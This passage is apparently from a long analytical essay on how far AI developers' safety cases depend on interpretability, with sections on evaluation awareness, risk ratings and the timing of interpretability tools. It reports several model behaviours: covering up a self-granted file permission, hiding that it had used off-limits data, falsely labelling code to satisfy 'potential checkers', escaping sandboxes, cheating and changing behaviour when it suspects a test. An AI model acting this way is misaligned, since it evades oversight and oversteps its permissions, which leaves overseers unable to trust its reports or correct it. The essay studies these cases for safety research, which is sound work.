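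In one run of the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 refused to blackmail the engineer and gave ethical reasons. Its written reasoning did not mention a test, but one NLA description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Across the whole test, however, the model stated its suspicion more often than the NLA descriptions showed it.

The 5% figure could be noise, because NLAs make many mistakes. According to The Decoder, NLAs are right about 64% of the time when they make claims about general topics, but only 24% of the time when they give specific quotations or numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with other interpretability techniques and by varying the prompts. If the readings are roughly right, they are the kind of signal beyond behavioural methods that Anthropic's Roadmap called for that same month, since someone who read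 only the model's written reasoning would have concluded that it rarely suspected a test.

Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* shows how much weight the company gave to interpretability. It rates the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 as very low but not negligible, based on three main claims about the model's goals. Anthropic argues that its current training is relatively unlikely to produce a model with consistent dangerous goals, that its alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6, and that the model is very unlikely to be able to hide them from such an assessment. It considers none of these claims sufficient on its own.

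Interpretability contributes to the second and third claims. Researchers spent several person-weeks on an open-ended investigation of the model's internals. Anthropic thought this would probably have caught misaligned goals active in many kinds of situation, but did not expect it to catch goals inactive in the situations the researchers studied. It also wrote that it did not understand its models' internal states well enough to reach a definitive verdict from them. It compared this to neuroscience, which can't yet rule out deception in people, and concluded that it had to look for several kinds of evidence pointing the same way.

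Without the evidence from those person-weeks, the rating would lose some support but probably stand. It would still rest on Anthropic's experience with the similar Opus 4.5, the simulated scenarios, the records of early use and the external tests. It would also rest on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task while appearing to do only its main job. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning, so a model with similar skill and a real hidden goal would probably have been unable to keep that goal secret for long.

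The steering results are harder to remove without weakening the case. Anthropic calls evaluation awareness the biggest challenge to its alignment assessments, and it ran most of the evaluations that mattered both with and without steering. Without the steered runs, Anthropic could respond to that challenge only with more realistic scenarios and observations from real use. Interpretability was still only a useful addition to the overall case, but it helped with the most serious problem.

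Anthropic says so when a decision depends mainly on one kind of evidence. In the same report, its judgement that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher rests "primarily" on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought better tools could make the model a replacement within three months. Anthropic does not present interpretability as the primary evidence in its sabotage argument.

The removal test measures whether evidence supports a conclusion, so it doesn't capture the effect of the NLA readings, which gave people a reason to trust the behavioural results less. If a reviewer leaves out the readings, the case for Opus 4.6 looks slightly stronger than it is.

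### Concealment in early versions of Mythos Preview

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of customers in April 2026. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that an early version inserted code into a file to give itself permission for an edit it was not supposed to make. It then removed the traces and called this innocent tidying. Patterns linked to concealment and strategic manipulation were active in the model at the time, and an NLA described the step as a "cleanup to avoid detection".

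In another test, the model came across the answer to a numerical problem in a database that was off limits. Instead of reporting this, it gave an estimate with a range narrow but not suspiciously narrow, and the NLA description mentioned cheating with "plausible deniability". The Decoder describes a third case, in which the model was told not to use macros or Python scripts. It used Python anyway and added a variable to its code stating that it had used no macro. Its written reasoning did not mention anyone checking the work, but the NLA description referred to "potential checkers".

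All three acts left visible evidence in the model's code or answers. The internals added evidence about why the model did these things. That can change what a developer does next, because a model that tidies up carelessly needs a different remedy from one that hides what it did. The first case is the most convincing because two kinds of reading agreed. Anthropic saw this behaviour only in earlier versions, and was fairly confident that the model was trying to finish the user's task by unwanted means and had no separate goal of its own.

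Interpretability was less useful for finding the worst behaviour. *Section 4a*, part of an online summary of the model's system card, describes a new 24-hour testing period before Anthropic gave its staff access to the model in tools that let it act as an agent. A team with members from alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen kinds of assessment and found no consistent misaligned goals. The team missed the most concerning behaviour, and Anthropic first learned of it later, by monitoring how its staff used the model. A day is a short time for interpretability work, so this result is weak evidence about what a longer investigation could have found.

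The summary's *Overview* also reports that the model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of audit transcripts. In its April risk update, Anthropic addressed this concern mainly with records of real use inside the company, where there is no test to recognise. Its secondary evidence came from steering. When researchers suppressed the patterns for recognising tests, the model became modestly more likely to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions, but deception and power-seeking changed little. Anthropic said this was in line with previous models. It judged the two kinds of evidence together to be enough to keep the risk of being misled by evaluation awareness low.

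Anthropic's argument about extreme or hostile situations comes close to depending on interpretability. Ordinary office work contains few such situations, so the company relied on simulated audits to cover them. But a model may recognise an audit, and the steering results were part of the reason for trusting the audits anyway. Without those results, the claim about extreme situations would lose much of its support.

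That support was already weak. Anthropic had no direct evidence that steering would reliably expose a model that misbehaves only when it believes a situation is real, and it did not use steering in its most realistic audits. In a separate exercise, researchers trained a model to put flaws into code only after working through several sessions with the same memory file, and Anthropic's audit failed to detect it. Anthropic accepted that its audits may miss behaviour that rarely or never appears in the situations they cover.

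The overall risk rating for Mythos Preview was very low, but higher than for previous models. It rested on assessments of how likely the model was to attempt something harmful and of how likely monitoring and security were to stop it. The second assessment does not depend on steering results, and most of the evidence for the first came from observed behaviour and training records. The rating would therefore probably survive the removal test, although one part of the argument for it might not.

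### Why the rating went up

Later models showed some of the same patterns. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicated the model knew these actions were transgressive while taking them. The model also sometimes recognised tests without saying so. In another system card that month, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 said significantly more often than earlier models that it suspected a test.

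Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The company attributed the change to its greater uncertainty after recent incidents involving its models' behavior in cybersecurity evaluations. It gave this reason even though months of interpretability readings had already pointed to concealment and to models recognizing tests without saying so.

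People learned about the main incidents of 2026 from the effects and records of what the agents did. According to OpenAI's August incident report, Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI discovered that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR then examined the agents' behaviour, reasoning and messages. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other model actions that ordinary activity logs would record, such as running commands on a server through a software flaw and submitting a sensitive form on a real website.

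The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the argument about misalignment into eight claims. One is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, widespread misalignment that nobody knows about. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, its experience with training processes that researchers designed to go wrong, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. Interpretability contributes mainly to the alignment assessment, which would be weaker without it.

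The report also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that the company considers its methods for measuring evaluation awareness imperfect and intends to maintain parallel lines of argument. In other words, Anthropic is trying to build a case that would still hold if any one kind of evidence, including interpretability, were lost.

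Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks after the Mythos 5.1 card, keeps the rating at "low" and refers to the August report for the reasons. Researchers did measure test recognition inside Opus 5.5, but the August argument would be largely the same without that measurement.

### Mythos 5.2 and the effect of recognising a test

In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, again two versions of one model. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the outputs of both versions mentioned suspicion of being tested more often than those of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict, but still rated the risk as low. It based that rating on monitoring during training, reviews of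 internal transcripts, external testing and interpretability. The removal test takes away interpretability and leaves the other three.

The interpretability part had become more systematic by then. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a process in which an investigator with interpretability tools examines each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10 for the model's recognition that it was being tested. A score of 6 or more means the interpretability readings connect that recognition to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% for Opus 5.

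The table shows these scores alongside the results of a behavioural test that Help Net Security describes. Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep a program away from other systems. The models could solve most of the tasks only by escaping the sandbox.

| Model | Transcripts where internal test recognition shaped a choice | Tasks where the model used credentials or files outside the sandbox |
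|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% | 21% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% | 3.1% |

The scores give little support to the idea that newer models stay in the sandbox only because they have become better at spotting tests. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 recognised tests about equally often in the audits, yet Mythos 5.1 broke out of the sandbox more than six times as often. But the audits and the sandbox tasks are different tests, and a model may recognise one more easily than the other.

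The scores don't measure how much recognition changes behaviour, or in which direction. cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of this for Mythos 5.2, so readers can't tell how far to adjust their confidence in the other results.

An outside experiment produced a rough estimate without looking inside the model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

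Combining the two figures gives an idea of what is at stake. Suppose a model recognises 43% of tests and that recognition always cuts misconduct to 7/34 of its usual rate. The rate that testers measure would then be

0.43 × 7/34 + 0.57 ≈ 0.66

of the rate in real use, so real misconduct would be about 1.5 times as common as the tests suggest. Even if recognition stopped all misconduct, the true rate would be at most 1/0.57, or about 1.75, times the measured one. If the model recognised 95% of tests, it could be 20 times as high.

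The calculation assumes that recognition is equally common in every kind of test, which may be wrong. If a model recognises nearly all the scenarios designed to elicit serious harm but few of the dull ones, an average of 43% would be falsely reassuring. Anthropic could learn more by publishing its readings separately for each kind of scenario and reporting how steering changes behaviour.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

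OpenAI has studied the same problem by editing models' written reasoning. The Decoder describes a 2025 study it ran with Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Covert actions became more common when researchers removed statements about being in a test from the reasoning, and rarer when they added them. The design resembles Anthropic's steering, except that it changes words instead of activations. Anyone can read the edits, but the method can't remove a suspicion that the model never wrote down.

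In its 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI called for auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought. This is an argument for developing methods such as interpretability, but it doesn't imply that OpenAI relied on them when it approved Astra.

Members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, quoted in Gravity7's personal essay *The Evaluative Other*, found in their research that Gemini did not reliably behave better when it recognised a scenario as artificial. When it took the scenario for a puzzle or a contest, it behaved less ethically, and in one case it reasoned that blackmail was undeniably the solution. If other models react in the same way, recognising a test could make a model look worse than it is, and a percentage like Anthropic's 43% would not show which way the results are biased.

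The quoted example again comes from written reasoning, although interpretability researchers reported it. Neither the Gemini finding nor the Apollo study was an argument for releasing a particular model, so neither shows how much interpretability counts when Google DeepMind or OpenAI decides whether to release one. Anthropic's risk reports describe the part interpretability plays in the argument, so Anthropic is easier to judge, but it may not be typical.

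### How far present practice depends on interpretability

Interpretability has so far been a useful addition to Anthropic's assessments, but it was not the main basis for the verdict in any of them. It came closest to being necessary in the assessment of Mythos Preview, where steering helped to justify trust in audits of extreme situations.

The published ratings give no sign that an alarming interpretability reading influences the people who decide. The share of transcripts with internal test recognition rose from 35% to 43% between Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2, and the misalignment risk rating stayed at "low". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the risk of Mythos 5.2 is low, but thinks such ratings are ultimately "a function of vibes": Anthropic collects a lot of data and then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If he is right, the removal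 test may be too precise for these decisions, because an alarming reading might influence them even if the written argument would stand without it.

Among these models, there is no known case of Anthropic delaying or changing a release because of an interpretability finding, though one may exist, since companies don't publish every reason for a delay. The closest known example is a correction to training, in which NLA readings led researchers to the faulty data that caused Opus 4.6's answers in Russian.

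Anthropic relies on interpretability only to a limited extent, partly because the tools are limited. In February it wrote that it could not reach a definitive verdict from internals, so it had to build its case on other evidence. Some of that evidence has since become harder to interpret. The company considered evaluation awareness adequately managed for Opus 4.6, but by November it warned that this awareness made Mythos 5.2's behaviour harder to predict. If models begin to recognise nearly every test, ordinary test results will count for less, and a developer that wants to keep the same rating will need more evidence from interpretability or from its records of real use. The Decoder reports that Anthropic plans to make NLAs a standard part of its pre-release audits.

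## Whether the tools will be ready in time

Developers may come to need more from interpretability than it can provide today. The timing premise is that the tools will be good enough by the time they are needed. The ready date is the day interpretability can first do the job a safety case requires, such as catching 99% of hidden aims. The need date is the day a developer first has a model whose safety case requires that job. The premise is true if the ready date comes first.

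Developers have some control over when the tools will be needed. The firm with the power grid needs them by the day it wants to hand over control to AI, and it can postpone that day by leaving operators in charge. Forecasters usually predict when AI will reach some very high level of ability, and people who argue about timing use those predictions in place of the date the tools will be needed.

### Five to ten years against one or two

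In his April 2025 essay, Amodei said he would "bet strongly" that interpretability, on its current trajectory, would become a reliable way to diagnose problems "in even very advanced AI" within 5 to 10 years, or between April 2030 and April 2035. He called this an "MRI for AI". But he also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If it did, it would precede reliable diagnosis by at least two years and three months (from the end of 2027 to April 2030), and possibly by more than nine years.

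The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* contrasts Amodei's estimate of 5 to 10 years with a forecast by Kokotajlo and others of human-level AI as early as 2027. It warns that policymakers would then have to choose between deploying powerful systems that nobody understands and slowing down while rivals move ahead.

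Amodei's estimate of 5 to 10 years is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027, which he stated a few paragraphs later. The goal may be a target and the estimate a forecast, since a company can aim for 2027 while its chief executive thinks 2030 or later is more likely. They may also describe different achievements, because a tool that finds most problems in the models of 2027 could still be unable to diagnose a much more advanced one. Or Amodei may have meant 5 to 10 years as an outer limit and thought earlier success quite possible. He doesn't say which he meant, and only the last reading gives the timing premise much support. On the first, Anthropic would probably miss its goal, and on the second, it would meet the goal with a tool too weak for the systems that worried him.

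His forecast for powerful AI changed little over the following year. Semafor reported in January 2026 that he thought it could be two years away. A few weeks later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that his hunch was 2026 or perhaps 2027, and that he wouldn't be surprised to be off by a year or two. He was 90% confident it would arrive within ten years. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. The company has also planned around an early date. In May it doubted that isolated computer networks were a practical security measure for the next one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed".

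At the slow end, Patel put to Amodei the view of someone who has watched steady progress since 2012 and expects a human-like agent by 2035. Amodei's range for interpretability also ends in 2035, so on this view the tools might well come first. Even Amodei, who gives a 90% chance that powerful AI arrives by early 2036, leaves a one-in-ten chance that it arrives later.

These forecasts concern different events. A "country of geniuses" is a great many copies of a system with exceptional ability in most fields. Anthropic's statement about early 2027 would be true even if AI greatly sped up research teams without replacing them. Neither event marks the date when the tools will be needed. They might be needed sooner, for a less capable model with wide access to computer systems, or later, if the developer of a more capable model could keep it contained.

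### What a year is worth

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the need date. Suppose the ready date is equally likely to fall at any time between April 2030 and April 2035. For a need date inside that window, the chance that the tools come first is

(need date − April 2030) / 5 years

The chance is zero for any earlier need date and 100% for any later one. The table also shows the effect of delaying the need date by a year or two without slowing interpretability research.

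| Need date | No delay | One year's delay | Two years' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2027 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| October 2029 | 0% | 10% | 30% |
| October 2032 | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| 2050 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A year of delay adds 20 percentage points to the chance that the tools are ready in time if the need date stays inside the window. It adds nothing if the need date stays before the window or if the tools were going to arrive first anyway. People who expect powerful AI in 2027 are usually the most eager to gain a year, but in this example they would need almost three years of delay before the chance began to rise.

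Someone unsure about the need date can average over the possibilities. With a 50% chance that it falls before April 2030, a 30% chance that it falls at some random point in the window, and a 20% chance that it falls later, the tools come first with probability

0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.35

The 0% and 100% figures in the table result from assuming an even spread with sharp cutoffs. Amodei did not rule out a breakthrough before 2030, so the true chance for 2027 is small but not zero. The 100% for 2050 also assumes that the tools will arrive at all, which Nanda and Bengio have both questioned. If a reader gives these critics a 40% chance of being right, every figure is multiplied by 0.6. The chance for October 2032 then falls to 30%, the chance for 2050 falls to 60%, and a year of delay inside the window adds 12 points.

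Amodei's point that progress isn't all or nothing also counts against the idea that the tools will become ready on a single date. A tool that caught half of all hidden aims in 2027 would make a clean audit some evidence that a model has none, though not enough for the power-grid firm. Tools that came too late for the first models that needed them could still check every later model. This is a good argument for hurrying, but it means giving up the timing premise for those first models, and later checks would help little if one of those models did irreversible damage.

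### The shorter race before each release

Even a mature method can be late, because researchers have to apply it to each new model. When Anthropic set its February 2026 goal for alignment, which has since been retired, it warned that interpretability work on new frontier models was "at risk of taking longer than initial release dates". Much of this work can't start until the model exists, because researchers train a sparse autoencoder or a natural language autoencoder on the activations of one model. Someone then has to investigate the results, and for Claude Opus 4.6 that investigation alone took several person-weeks.

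Suppose interpretability work produces a verdict on a model eight weeks after training ends, the developer releases the model after five weeks, and a successor finishes training every twelve weeks. The model is the developer's newest public one from week 5 to week 17, so the public uses it without a verdict for a quarter of that time. Now suppose AI speeds up development, so that a successor finishes training every six weeks and the developer releases each model after two. The model is then the newest one from week 2 to week 8. The verdict still arrives in week 8, so the public uses the model without a verdict for that entire time, although the interpretability method is no worse than before.

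A developer can hold a model back until the interpretability work is done. But *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) explains that during every week of delay, rivals can release a better model and win customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests on GPT-6 Astra. According to Rodriguez, the testers then told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. She adds that since 2025 OpenAI's safety framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A developer would therefore be under the most pressure to skip a slow method when another company had just skipped the same step.

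The tools may also be needed before public release, because a model that automates AI research does that work inside the company before any customer sees it. Anthropic's goal required a full audit before the public release of a significantly more capable model. But the company wrote that its Responsible Scaling Officer "can (and usually will)" allow temporary internal use before the audit is complete, as long as the audit follows within a reasonable period. For an automated researcher, the tools could be needed during that period.

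Anthropic has since promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Three researchers could do six person-weeks of investigation in that time, roughly as much as Opus 4.6 received. The wording also seems to let safety researchers use the new model from the first day. But the quoted passage commits Anthropic only to waiting, so an unfinished audit would not extend the wait.

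### More researchers

Both races would be easier to win if interpretability advanced faster, and the most direct way to speed it up is to have more people work on it. In 2025 Amodei called the research arguably more important than the new models that got more attention. He urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into it, and warned that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage in industries that value explanations. He also appealed to academics, since parts of the work need little computing power, and to neuroscientists, who can collect data from artificial networks much more easily than from brains.

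The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes publicly funded grants and prizes, tax credits, and a preference for interpretable systems when the US government buys AI. It also recommends that federal agencies sign research agreements with interpretability groups, which would then work on security weaknesses that government testers find.

An increase in effort could matter a lot if powerful AI is a few years away. Suppose it doubled the pace of research from January 2027. This would halve the remaining 3.25 to 8.25 years, so the tools would arrive between about August 2028 and February 2031 instead of between April 2030 and April 2035. The chance of having them in time would rise from zero to about 55% if they were needed by the end of 2029, but would stay at zero if they were needed by the end of 2027.

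Doubling the number of researchers would probably not double the pace, however. Newcomers need training, and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Outsiders mostly study open models, while the tools will probably be needed first for models inside a few companies. Public funding is also slow. On the route the memo describes, a government council names interpretability a strategic priority, the budget office instructs agencies to plan for it, agencies request the money, and Congress approves it, all before anyone can award a grant. These priorities are meant to guide research over three to five years, which is sensible for basic science but too long if the tools are needed by 2027.

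Researchers also disagree about what extra people should do. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Lewis Smith, Nanda and other members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that they had turned away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. They now choose problems that they think they can directly help solve on the way to human-level AI, and they measure progress by experiment. This may produce useful tools sooner, but one of the best-known teams in the field is no longer aiming mainly for the kind of complete understanding that Olah described in 2023. If Cammarata is right that networks are already largely readable, progress towards that older aim could speed up without more people, but he has yet to publish the results this depends on.

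### AI systems as researchers

AI could supply far more research labour than universities can. AI agents already label features, group them into circuits and carry out alignment audits. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that AI systems pointed in the right direction would probably be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. His 2025 estimate of when interpretability would be ready assumed its "current trajectory", so the tools might be ready sooner if AI contributes a lot.

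The difficulty is that the same labour also speeds up work on capabilities. Let *I* be the years of interpretability work left at today's pace and *C* the years until the need date at today's pace. If AI multiplies the two paces by *a* and *b*, the tools come first only if

I / a < C / b

or, rearranged, a / b > I / C. In January 2027, the start of Amodei's range for interpretability is 3.25 years away. With a need date at the end of 2027, *C* is 1, so AI would have to speed up interpretability more than 3.25 times as much as it speeds up capabilities. If it tripled both, the tools would be about nine months late instead of 27. That is a real improvement, but AI would still reach the need date first.

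Whether AI will help interpretability more than capabilities depends partly on how easily it can check its own work. Amodei told Patel that he was very confident about tasks with verifiable results, such as coding, and slightly less sure about tasks like making a fundamental scientific discovery. Much capabilities research is easy to score, because a new training method either improves a model's results or doesn't. An AI system can score some interpretability work in a similar way, for instance by measuring how well a sparse autoencoder rebuilds activations, but there is no known correct answer for what a circuit in a large model means. Audits of models with planted flaws are a natural target for automation because the correct answers are known. An AI system could then become very good at finding planted flaws without getting much better at finding flaws that arise on their own.

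Anthropic worries that automated AI research could make progress too fast for governance or safety measures to keep up, so one of its new policy goals is to publish a proposal on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027. It has promised to explain why if it decides not to publish one.

A system good enough to finish the work on interpretability may also be the first one that developers need interpretability to trust. The plan therefore works best if there is a period in which models can do most of the research but are still weak enough for developers to approve them on other evidence. Nobody knows how long that period would be, and it could be short if models are improving quickly. Developers might get around this by having an untrusted model propose explanations that people or weaker models can test, as researchers did when they swapped "Texas" for "California". But those people and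 weaker models would work more slowly and would still have a lot to check.

Eli Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo at the AI Futures Project, doubts that AI labour will solve the timing problem. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he calls the companies' plans for using AI to accelerate safety research "nebulous". Even with that help, he does not think anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. His claim covers all of alignment, so it doesn't rule out a useful interpretability tool in that time.

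### Spending a lead over China

If interpretability can't be made fast enough, governments might instead give it more time. In 2025 Amodei proposed doing this with export controls on advanced AI chips. If the controls kept the United States and other democracies one or two years ahead of China, those countries could use part of their lead to improve interpretability before building the most powerful systems. Without controls, he expected the United States and China to reach powerful AI at the same time, and competition to prevent any slowdown. He thought even one or two years could decide whether an "AI MRI" essentially worked when it was needed.

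On his own figures, the plan would need some luck to work. Adding two years to the end of 2027 gives the end of 2029, three months before his range for interpretability begins. The plan would work if researchers progressed somewhat faster than he expected or if powerful AI came somewhat later, and both are quite possible.

Also, a lead over China provides time only if the companies that hold it stop racing one another. Export controls do not prevent OpenAI from overtaking an American rival that pauses to study its model.

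People who want more caution disagree about how large the American lead is. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz thinks it is larger than Amodei does, and agrees with him that it is large enough for the United States to take reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and that the lead is much shorter than that. Both could be right, because the lead may be long enough for some precautions but too short to make the risk very small.

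Amodei still wants tighter controls, and Mowshowitz reports that he backs three bills in the US Congress. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he argued in September 2026 that widening the American lead over the next three to five years could give both countries more room to negotiate limits. That period would end between 2029 and 2031, after he expects powerful AI to arrive. The controls may help diplomacy, but on that schedule much of the extra lead would come too late for the first models that need checking.

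### Slowing the frontier

In April 2025 Amodei compared fighting the market for a slowdown to trying to stop a freight train with a toe, but in September 2026 he asked for a slowdown himself. He explained that slowing down had made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. In his view, the models of that period could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them would have revealed little about the risks. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and argued that an extra year or two before they reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it to advance alignment. The Indian Express reports that the uses he listed for the time included interpretability, better operations and more testing.

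His argument applies well to interpretability. Researchers could observe patterns linked to concealment in Claude Mythos Preview only because the model was capable of concealment. An earlier pause would have given them more time, but with models in which there was less to find.

The length of the slowdown is a weaker point. Two extra years would move a need date at the end of 2027 to the end of 2029, a few months short of April 2030. If Amodei's hunch about powerful AI is two years too early, the same slowdown would move the need date from the end of 2029 to the end of 2031 and give the tools about a 35% chance of being ready. Amodei did not claim that a year or two would complete interpretability, and the time could also go to safeguards that need less of it. But a safety plan that depends on the tools would need a longer slowdown or better luck.

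Companies have offered much smaller steps. In his November essay, Amodei suggested a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Lifland and his colleagues modelled the effect, generously assuming that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. The median result was a delay of about 2 months in the full automation of AI research and about 3.5 to 5 months in the automation of nearly all white-collar work. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it applied throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the first by about 2 weeks and the second by about 4. The model gives wide ranges around all these figures.

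In the earlier example, if the need date falls inside the window, a five-month delay would add about 8 percentage points to the chance that the tools are ready in time, and a four-week delay would add about 1.5. If the need date falls before April 2030, neither delay would add anything. Lifland still considers the 14-day wait worthwhile, partly as practice for longer ones.

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, is less forgiving. He compares the AI companies to a driver in thick fog who knows the Grand Canyon is nearby. After the September essay, he pictured Amodei slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, when the right thing to do was to stop. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85. He assumes there will be six more generations of Claude once AI begins to improve itself rapidly, so the 14-day waits would total 84 days.

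A larger slowdown needs the agreement of competitors and governments. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's proposal, but that President Trump rejected it and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to hold back China's AI development. The Indian Express reports that Amodei does not want American companies to slow down while Chinese ones are free to continue. He has suggested starting with narrow agreements, such as testing powerful models before release, and working towards a mutual speed limit on AI that improves itself. Governments would also have to agree on what to limit. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier that companies are supposed to pace, though he still preferred pacing to a pause.

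Lifland would go much further and have companies pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown. If the negotiations failed, development would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. In the calculation above, only this proposal could by itself move a need date in 2027 well into the 2030s. It is also the hardest to bring about, since two rival governments would have to agree and then verify each other's compliance.

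Amodei still thinks a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the world would lose AI's benefits in the meantime. He also believes that developers can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei does not explain why he expects to find out in time if he is wrong. If interpretability tools are not ready by then, Anthropic's decision about whether to stop will depend on other evidence, such as behavioural tests and models' written reasoning.

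## Main route or one safeguard among several

Researchers have to choose what to work on, and developers have to choose what to rely on, before anyone knows whether the five premises are true. Even someone who thinks each premise is likely has reason to doubt that all five are true. Some researchers aim for complete understanding anyway, because they think nothing else would justify confidence in a very capable model. Others use partial understanding to solve particular safety problems. A third group would put most of the effort into safeguards that require little understanding of the model.

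### Gao's case for understanding everything

Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI researchers who built the weight-sparse transformers, makes a personal case in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that the field should keep trying to fully understand how neural networks work.

Gao compares two ways to find a fault in a program. A programmer can add lines that print intermediate values and rerun the program repeatedly, learning a little each time and perhaps forming a misleading picture. Or she can use a debugger to inspect the program as it runs, and discover at once that several of her assumptions were wrong. Gao expects deep understanding to help in the same way when researchers can't tell from a model's behaviour what it is doing, for instance whether it is scheming.

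Gao also wants knowledge that will still apply to future models. People sometimes fix software by changing settings until it works, and then don't know when it will fail again. A developer who knows why a safety method works can tell which changes to the model would break it. Gao thinks many less ambitious methods will certainly break at some point, and that their users are hoping they last long enough.

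The best argument that only deep understanding could give strong assurance about very capable systems depends on what people want from safety research. Rohin Shah, whom Google DeepMind's interpretability team credits with reaching many of its conclusions first, argued in an online discussion that methods such as monitoring written reasoning could prevent a catastrophe, though perhaps without anyone knowing beforehand that they would. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, prefers work that would let people know in advance that it had succeeded. Methods of the kind Shah describes can make the world safer, but a firm deciding whether to give a model control of a power grid needs to know in advance that its safety methods have worked.

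Gao proposes tests to measure progress toward full understanding. Researchers can write down when a feature should be active, use the description to predict its activity, and run the model on the predictions in place of the real activations. If the explanation is good, the model should perform as well as before. Causal scrubbing is a similar test for circuits. It swaps in activity from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap should make no difference. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests, so researchers use weaker ones. To Gao, this leaves plenty of room to measure progress, though it also shows that full understanding is far off.

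Gao measures progress against a well-known 2022 study. The circuit it found for one simple language behaviour had more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left the ordinary neurons unexplained. His team's sparse models handle tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often understand the whole circuit in a day. Gao admits that the comparison is not quite fair, because his team built new models to be readable instead of interpreting existing ones. He next hopes for a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, a 2018 model, which would teach researchers how to produce an interpretable GPT-2.

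One commenter thought that full human understanding of a model was impossible in principle. To answer even one question about a model with certainty, a person would have to show that no hidden structure anywhere in it overturns the answer, which would require knowing every detail. A strong argument could replace proof, but the backup components in some networks make even that hard to provide. If the standard drops far enough, the programme becomes hard to distinguish from a pragmatic one. The commenter still wanted the work to continue because much of it might carry over to very different AI systems.

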